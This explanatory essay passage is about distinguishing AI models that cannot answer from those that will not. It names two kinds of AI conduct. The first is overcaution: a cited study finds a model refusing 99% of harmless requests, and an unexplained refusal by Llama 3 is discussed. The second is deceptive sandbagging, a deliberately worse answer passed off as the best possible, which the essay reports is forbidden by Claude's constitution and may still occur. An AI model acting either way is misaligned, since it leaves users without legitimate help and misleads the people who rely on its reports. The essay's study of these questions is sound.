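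Refusal rates are also a poor guide to whether a model recognises harm. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that under one test condition a model refused 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones.

### Rules about declining openly

It would be easier to tell "cannot" from "will not" if models always said when they were declining. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes how it wants them to behave. According to a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, if Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should not deceptively *sandbag*, which means giving a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do. Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means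 it may keep its reasons for declining to itself if it considers this prudent, but should be open that it isn't helping.

By this standard, the grandfather could tell the dictionary editor that he would rather not say the slur, without explaining why, but he couldn't pretend never to have heard it. "I can't help with that" is a borderline case. It may be true in the sense Erica Jong's narrator meant when she said she couldn't, but a user could easily take it as an admission of ignorance. "I won't help with that" would be clearer but less polite.

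There are good reasons to let a model withhold its explanation. If someone asks whether a particular mixture would poison a person, and the model replies that it can't say because the mixture is deadly, the explanation answers the question. By explaining, the model could also reveal private information about someone else or accuse an innocent user of planning a crime.

But von Recum and colleagues object that unexplained refusals leave users uninformed, and a user who doesn't know the reason can't correct a misunderstanding. Someone who asked Llama 3 about strangling options could have cleared up the confusion at once if the refusal had given violence as the reason. A sensible default would be to give the reason unless the reason itself could do harm.

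An observer trying to tell "cannot" from "will not" needs to know that a model is declining more than why. But even an open refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied, and a rule against sandbagging doesn't guarantee that a model won't do it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told an audience in September that he would not say Claude follows the document 100% of the time.

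Honesty is also not enough if a model is mistaken about what it knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with the wrong paper, and nothing in the researchers' account suggests that it was hiding anything. A model that follows the rule perfectly will report its refusals openly, but observers will still need to test what it says about its own knowledge.
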